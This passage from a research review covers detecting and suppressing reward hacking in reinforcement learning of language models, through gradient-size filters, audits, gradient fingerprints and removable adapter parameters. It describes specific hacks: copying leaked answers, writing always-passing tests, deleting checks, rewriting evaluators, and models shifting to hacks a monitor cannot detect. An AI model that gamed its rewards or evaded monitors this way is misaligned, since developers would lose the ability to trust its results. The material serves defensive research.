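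Auditing flagged rollouts fails if hacks have ordinary gradients. If the filter flags hacks no more often than other ordinary-looking rollouts, only about 1% of the flagged rollouts would be hacks, and the auditor would do better with a random sample. Some random audits are therefore worth keeping in any case.

A new hack would also be much rarer than 2%. If it appeared in one of every 10,000 rollouts and the catch rates stayed the same, the auditor would need to read about 390 flagged rollouts on average to find one, compared with 10,000 under random sampling. The first discovery is especially valuable because the developers can then close the loophole and search earlier rollouts for the same hack.

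### Practical costs of quarantine

Holding rollouts back is awkward under GRPO, as dropping them is, because each rollout's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Holding back the whole group avoids this problem but delays far more rollouts. With groups of 16 and the 53 flags scattered at random, about 58% of groups would contain at least one flagged rollout. An option that delays only the flagged rollouts is to save each one with its original advantage, train on the others, and use it later if the auditor clears it.

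Rollouts also go stale while they wait for review, because the model that generated them keeps changing. A quick automatic audit, such as a hidden test suite, may clear a rollout in time for the same update. After a slow human review, it may be better to sample new responses to the same prompt than to train on the old one.

### Using a few labels to correct the update

A single audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with it, so audits remove the ambiguity behind the impossibility proof. Moya and colleagues use them to push the model away from known hacks. If $g_R$ is the reward gradient and $p_A$ is the probability of the hacks that auditors have found, the parameters move in the direction

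$$g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_A$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $P_\perp$ removes the part that lies along $g_R$, so the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any reduction in hacks must come with an equal gain in correct responses.

They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task that asked it to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error before it, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After some supervised training on correct answers, hacks and failures, the model went through 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each. Results on test prompts were:

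| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | One in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With correction but no projection | One in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing one in four accepted responses meant only 72 audits per run on average. The projection did not improve the final result, but it made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. All the runs capped the gradient norm at 1, including the GRPO run that ended with 97.2% hacks.

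The auditor's job was easy because hacks were already more common than correct answers at the starting point. If a hack occurs in one of 10,000 rollouts, 72 random audits have less than a 1% chance of including it. A size filter could help by directing more of the audits to unusual rollouts.

The trainer can audit flagged responses more often than others without biasing the correction, provided every accepted response has some known chance of being audited. It divides each discovered hack's contribution by that chance. In the invented batch, auditors could check all 53 flagged rollouts and a random 5% of the other 947, about 100 audits in total. Each flagged hack would count once. The random audits would find an average of 0.1 of the two missed hacks, but each one found would count 20 times, so the expected total would be the correct 20.

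These large weights make the estimate noisy. A single audited hack with a weight of 20 could dominate the correction in one batch and be absent from the next nineteen. Clipping the weighted gradients would then shrink the contributions that represent the missed hacks, which would bias the estimate.

### Using direction to extend the labels

Labels on some rollouts can help identify hacks in others if hacks push the parameters in similar directions. Wang and colleagues use this idea in gradient fingerprints (GRIFT). Like trusted-direction projection, GRIFT ignores gradient size. They choose the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most and calculate each response's gradient for a small set of added parameters in those layers. A random projection then compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers.

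A standard clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group, decides which group contains more hacks, and applies this judgement to the rest. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the expert and was not told what the loophole was.

On code problems with a leaked answer in the prompt, fingerprints detected hacks with an F1 score of about 80%. This score combines the share of hacks found with the share of flagged responses that were hacks. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the leaked answer.

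Wang and colleagues also used fingerprints to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses and kept those that earned the reward. They then removed the ones that looked like hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy without the loophole was:

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% |
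| Model at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on random rewarded responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on responses chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with no loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Here deletion improved the model, though it was far from perfect. This fits the comparison in the invented batch, because the fingerprints separated hacks from correct answers, not just unusual responses from ordinary ones.

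On the code problems, the expert could tell which group of responses was better, but the labels greatly understated how much hacking that group contained. The expert judged at least 94% of the sampled responses in the better group to be honest. When Wang and colleagues tested the responses by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one, only 55% to 59% of the better group passed, compared with about 9% of the other group.

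Fingerprints also work less well when a hack first appears. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so a hack in only 2% of rollouts would probably not get its own group. Detection on mathematics became worse at the other extreme, when more than 90% of the responses were hacks. Clustering only the rollouts flagged by a filter on gradient size might help. In the invented batch, hacks would make up a third of these, and gradient direction might separate them from the rare skills where size could not. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

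### Training flagged rollouts into removable parameters

Deleting flagged hacks can also lead a model to learn the hacks that the filter misses. Ward and colleagues trained a small language model on six simple tasks, with monitors that recognised only some forms of each hack. In one task, the model answered questions about objects and earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". Deleting the flagged rollouts nearly eliminated the detectable hacks across the six tasks, but the models learned the undetectable ones instead. Penalising the flagged rollouts had the same effect.

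GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) adds a removable and a permanent set of parameters to a frozen model. Rollouts that a monitor flags update only the removable set, while all others update both. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward, so the model has no incentive to switch to a hack that the monitor misses.

In the earlier group of 16 with four detected hacks and one missed hack, penalising the detected hacks raised the missed hack's advantage from 1.48 to 3.87. Deleting them before calculating the advantages would raise it to 3.32. GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's mean but includes them in the standard deviation, which gives the missed hack an advantage of 1.98.

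The main test used Countdown-Code, an environment in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. It returns its solution together with a test function, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. The model can therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, removing the check that each number appears once, or changing the problem. The monitor recognised only tests that always pass. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured its hacking rate:

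| Training | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected hacks | About 26%, by removing the number check |
| Both parameter sets trained on everything, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

Under the penalty, the model stopped using the detectable hack, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have thought it was honest. With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses used the detectable hack before the researchers deleted the removable parameters. After deletion, hacking of every kind was below its original rate. In a version of the task with no loophole, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training.

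These runs clipped the batch gradient to a norm of 0.2, a fifth of the usual limit. Without a penalty or routing, the model still learned to cheat on most problems. (Adam may have offset much of the lower limit's effect.)

It is not clear why GRAFT also suppressed hacks that the monitor never flagged. In Countdown-Code, the model was already earning the reward with the detectable hack, so it may have had less to gain from finding others. This can't explain the results on the simple tasks in which the model kept using undetectable hacks until the end of training but stopped once the removable parameters were removed. Ward and colleagues suggest that those parameters may have absorbed what the two kinds of hack had in common, but they call their evidence for this weak.

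GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially in the simple tasks when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could detect, though it often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. It failed when the detected and undetected hacks had too little in common. In an addition task, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. Another problem arose in a sorting task, where the model attempted the hack on every prompt and so produced no honest solutions for the permanent parameters to learn from.

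A norm filter would be a poor replacement for the monitor. The Countdown-Code monitor flagged only tests that always pass, whereas two-thirds of the rollouts the norm filter flags in the invented batch are not hacks. Routing all 53 flagged rollouts would train 16 of the 20 rare skills into the removable parameters, and deleting those parameters would remove most of what the model had learned from the rare skills. Developers could first compare the model with and without the removable parameters on hard problems, which they couldn't do if they had simply deleted the rollouts. But if those parameters held both hacks and skills, the developers would have to keep or delete them together. They could avoid this by auditing the flagged rollouts first and routing only the confirmed hacks.

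## Testing a filter before relying on it

Whether a filter suppresses hacks more than rare skills depends on the model, the task and the loophole. Developers can find out only by testing it where they already know which rollouts are hacks. A sensible first step is to measure gradients in an ordinary training run, since this may reveal that the filter can't work. Full training runs with and without the filter are worthwhile only if those measurements look promising.

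### Choosing a hack and a rare skill

The LeetCode environment suits testing a filter because the model finds the loophole by itself and the true tests label every rollout automatically. Wong and colleagues also record failed attempts to overwrite the tests, and correct solutions that overwrite them. When they evaluate the trained model, they rename the test function in case the model has just learned to write `run_tests()` every time.

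They have released two other environments. In one, a model answering medical questions earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the other, a model writes short biographies and learns to invent facts, under a reward that gives extra weight to the number of factual claims. The medical model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, so that environment is less useful for studying a hack's first appearance.

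EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker gives the true result. Developers could use some of the exploits to choose a filter's threshold and the rest to test it, which is closer to facing an unknown hack than testing on the same exploits. They could also use Countdown-Code or the mathematics problems with leaked answers.

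*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested other defences in the coding and medical environments. It compared penalties and negative rewards for detected hacks with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the hack to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, although results varied between runs. None of the interventions filtered by gradient size, but their results can serve as a baseline for a filter that does.

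For the rare skill, developers can use problems that the model solves in perhaps 1% to 5% of attempts and learns to solve when trained without the loophole. The hack and the skill should start at similar frequencies and occur in groups with similar pass rates. Otherwise, a difference in advantage could be mistaken for a difference between hacks and skills.

The starting solve rate for these problems should come from fresh samples, not the ones used to choose them. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a rise caused by selection for learning. When Zhang and colleagues reran tasks they had selected for failures, the success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% with no change to the system.

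The filter must not use the labels, and developers shouldn't use them to set its threshold or decide when to stop training. A filter tuned on a known hack may do much worse on an unknown one.

### Measuring norms before filtering anything

Developers can do the first run without a filter, save its rollouts and model checkpoints, and calculate the gradient norms afterwards at three points: when hacks make up about 1% of rollouts, when they are as common as correct answers, and when they dominate. For each rollout, they should record the norm with and without the advantage, the response's length and the group's pass rate.

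Hacks are scarce early in training. Wong and colleagues use batches of 256 rollouts, so a 1% hacking rate gives two or three hacks per batch. Finding 50 would take about 5,000 rollouts, which developers can sample from the saved checkpoint in groups of the usual size.

The gradient norms of hacks, rare-skill successes, ordinary successes and failures should go on the same plot. A useful summary is the probability that a randomly chosen hack has a larger norm than a randomly chosen rare-skill success. If it is 50%, hacks don't tend to have larger gradients. With 50 rollouts of each kind, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so 60% would be weak evidence and 75% strong evidence. Rollouts from the same problem provide less evidence than the same number from different problems. The plot is still necessary because a filter acts on the largest norms, and a single summary may not show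 how the two groups compare there.

If successes at rare skills produce gradient norms as large as those of early hacks, quarantine is the only size-based filter still worth testing, and only if both have clearly larger norms than ordinary rollouts.

### What per-sample norms cost

Training software normally adds the rollouts' gradients together as it computes them, so getting a separate norm for each rollout takes extra work. The simplest method is to process one rollout at a time, measure and clip its gradient, and add the result to a running total. This is slower than processing rollouts together and needs memory for a second gradient.

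Ghost clipping, a technique from private training, finds the norms without building the separate gradients. Suppose a rollout has $T$ tokens, including the prompt. In one linear layer, let $a_t$ be the input at token $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. If these vectors are the rows of matrices $A$ and $G$, the gradient for the layer's weights is $A^\top G$, and its squared norm is

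$$\lVert A^\top G \rVert^2 = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_s \cdot a_t)(g_s \cdot g_t)$$

For each rollout, the trainer adds up the squared gradient norms from all layers and calculates how much to shrink the gradient. As *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) explains, it then rescales each rollout's loss by that factor and runs a second backward pass, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a later technique, book-keeping, that needs only one backward pass. *FlashDP* (2025) includes a version of ghost clipping that limits each layer's gradient separately, so using it would test a different filter.

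The double sum makes ghost clipping expensive for long rollouts. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, avoid it by multiplying $G$ by a random matrix with only $k$ columns, which approximately preserves the norm. Their formulas give the following extra memory for one rollout in a layer of 8,192 by 2,048 weights, the largest linear layer they measured in Llama 3.2 1B:

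| Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the layer's gradient | 16.8 million numbers | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 2 million | 33.6 million | 512 million |
| Random projection, $k = 32$ | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |

Ghost clipping therefore stops saving memory in this layer at about 2,900 tokens. In fine-tuning at 4,096 tokens, random projection reduced the layer's peak memory by 39%, and accuracy stayed close to that of exact clipping.

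The projected norms are estimates. With $k = 32$, the estimate of a layer's squared norm has a standard deviation of at most 25% of the true value, and errors in different layers partly cancel. The estimates are precise enough to spot a gradient ten times the usual size, but the filter could misclassify rollouts near the threshold.

These methods may be unnecessary if the trainer updates only small added matrices, as Wong and colleagues do with LoRA adapters of rank 32. In a layer of the size above, the adapter would have 327,680 parameters, about a fiftieth of the full matrix. Storing each rollout's adapter gradient would take little memory, however long the rollout.

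### The comparison runs

If the measurements are promising, developers can train the same model on the same problems in seven ways:

| Run | Example setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | No limit on gradient size | Shows when the hack normally emerges |
| Global-norm clipping | Batch norm limited to 1.0 | Tests the usual safeguard |
| Per-sample clipping | Each rollout limited to the median norm of a clean run | Tests shrinking |
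| Top-fraction trimming | Largest 5% dropped | Tests deletion |
| Quarantine | Largest 5% held back and audited | Tests size as a guide for auditors |
| Lower learning rate | Average weight change matched to that of a filtered run | Tests whether slower training explains the result |
| Random dropping | A random 5% dropped | Tests whether size matters |

Wong and colleagues clip the batch gradient to 1.0 in every run, so anyone using their code has to turn clipping off except in runs that test it as the filter. Only the quarantine run uses the labels during training, and only for the rollouts it audits.

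Random dropping and trimming must treat the baseline the same way. When Wong and colleagues drop flagged rollouts, those rollouts don't count towards the group's advantages and contribute no policy gradient. The KL penalty still applies to them, so its overall strength stays about the same as in other runs.

Randomly dropping as many rollouts as the filter trims isn't always a fair comparison, because random dropping would often remove rollouts with advantages near zero, which trimming rarely does. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) points out that such rollouts contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A stricter control drops random rollouts with the same advantages as the ones the filter would remove. If trimming still reduces hacking more, the extra effect must come from the norm of the log-probability gradient, not from the removal of lone successes.

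This control is needed because discarding data at random can be harmless. Basnet (2026), in *Not All Transitions Matter*, trained small networks with PPO on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot hop. Randomly dropping 25% of the transitions, the single steps of an episode, gave about the same reward as using all of them. Basnet dropped these transitions after calculating the advantages from the complete data. Skipping steps before that calculation failed on the harder tasks. When Basnet dropped more than 25%, the policy's entropy began to drift while the reward still looked normal.

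If a filter drops 5% of rollouts without lowering the average reward, that doesn't show that those rollouts were bad or useless. But Basnet's result may not apply to language models, because neighbouring steps of one episode are much more alike than separate responses. On the two robot tasks, the runs that dropped 25% also used a smaller network and fewer passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping.

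In the LeetCode environment, each run took 8 to 12 hours on one H200 GPU. Ten runs of each of the seven kinds would take 560 to 840 GPU-hours. An eighth set of runs, with the loophole closed, would show how well the model can do without reward hacking.

### Equal steps and equal proxy reward

Comparing runs after the same number of steps can make a filter look selective when it only slows learning. Suppose every response in the LeetCode environment compiles, so the mean reward is 0.5 plus three times the share of responses that pass. After 200 steps, 10% of the unfiltered run's responses are correct and 80% are hacks, for a mean reward of 3.2. In the filtered run, 30% are correct and 20% are hacks, for a mean reward of 2.0, so the filter appears to have prevented most of the hacking.

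But suppose the unfiltered run also had a mean reward of 2.0 at step 100, again with 30% correct and 20% hacks. Then the filtered run has followed the same path at half the speed. If the filtered run had instead reached 2.0 with 48% correct and 2% hacks, the filter would have favoured correct solutions over hacks.

If a filter stops hacking altogether, the filtered run may never reach the rewards that hacking makes possible. Developers can then compare the filtered and unfiltered runs at the highest reward both reach, and compare the filtered run's final performance with that of a run trained without the loophole.

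Training on easier problems provides another baseline for judging a filter. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with ones that the model solved more often, hacking began about 70 steps later on average and took over in 60% of unmonitored runs instead of all of them. A size filter could have a similar effect, because removing lone successes on hard problems shifts training towards easier ones. A 70-step delay would therefore be too small a benefit to justify a filter that also makes the model lose rare skills.

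### How many problems and runs

Suppose an unfiltered model solves 20% of 500 hard problems and a filtered model solves 15%, with one attempt at each problem. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{500} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{500}} = 0.024$$

The five-point fall is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. But with this many problems, the test would miss a real fall of five points nearly half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 900 problems. With the 238 test problems in the LeetCode environment, the fall would be only 1.4 standard errors.

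Testing both models on the same problems helps because some problems are harder for both. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, results on the same customer-service tasks correlated at between 0.34 and 0.55. A correlation of 0.45 would reduce the standard error above to 0.018, and a test with 500 problems would then detect the fall about 80% of the time.

More problems can't compensate for too few training runs. If the solve rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between one run of each kind has a standard error of 4.2 points from that variation alone. With ten runs of each, it falls to 1.3. Using the same random seeds won't remove the variation. Zhang and colleagues found that even the simulated customer's first message differed in 59% of pairs with the same seed.

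Counting how many runs end in hacking is also an insensitive measure. If all ten unfiltered runs hack, a filter has to prevent hacking in at least five of its ten runs to pass a 5% significance test (Fisher's exact test). Easier problems prevented it in four, just short of that threshold. The number of steps before hacking takes over is a more sensitive measure, and by that measure easier problems had a clear effect.

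### Signs that the filter is failing

The most likely way to mistake a failed filter for a working one is to end the run before the hack has spread. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, let models rewrite the code that evaluated them. In both models they studied, the first attempts at hacking failed and hacking later rebounded, so someone testing a filter early could have wrongly credited it with those failures. As a check, Wong and colleagues extended their runs on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and hacking rates changed little. A filter needs a check at least that long, and a longer one if the earlier measurements suggest a tenfold slowdown.

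Average accuracy can hold steady while the model loses its rare skills, as the robot experiments with tighter caps showed, so testing a filter requires a separate score for the hard problems throughout training. A filter hasn't protected a model that stops hacking because it can no longer do the task. Wong and colleagues therefore count a run as hacked if its share of correct answers falls below half the original rate.

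Developers should also track which rollouts the filter removes. Early on, it might flag 40% of hacks and 4% of honest responses. If it later flags 1% of hacks and 30% of honest responses, it now favours hacks over honest responses. This can happen as hacks become common, even if the threshold stays the same. Outside a test, nobody has labels showing which rollouts are hacks, so developers can detect the change only by auditing both flagged and unflagged rollouts.

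Heavy filtering can also shrink the useful part of each batch. Wong and colleagues warn that if a filter drops many rollouts, more groups end up with equal rewards and therefore no gradient. So the training log should include the number of rollouts that still affect the update.

Small gradients are not evidence that a model is safe. Zhang and colleagues note that if each response passes with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If a model hacks successfully 99% of the time and fails otherwise, about 85% of groups of 16 have identical rewards and therefore no policy gradient.
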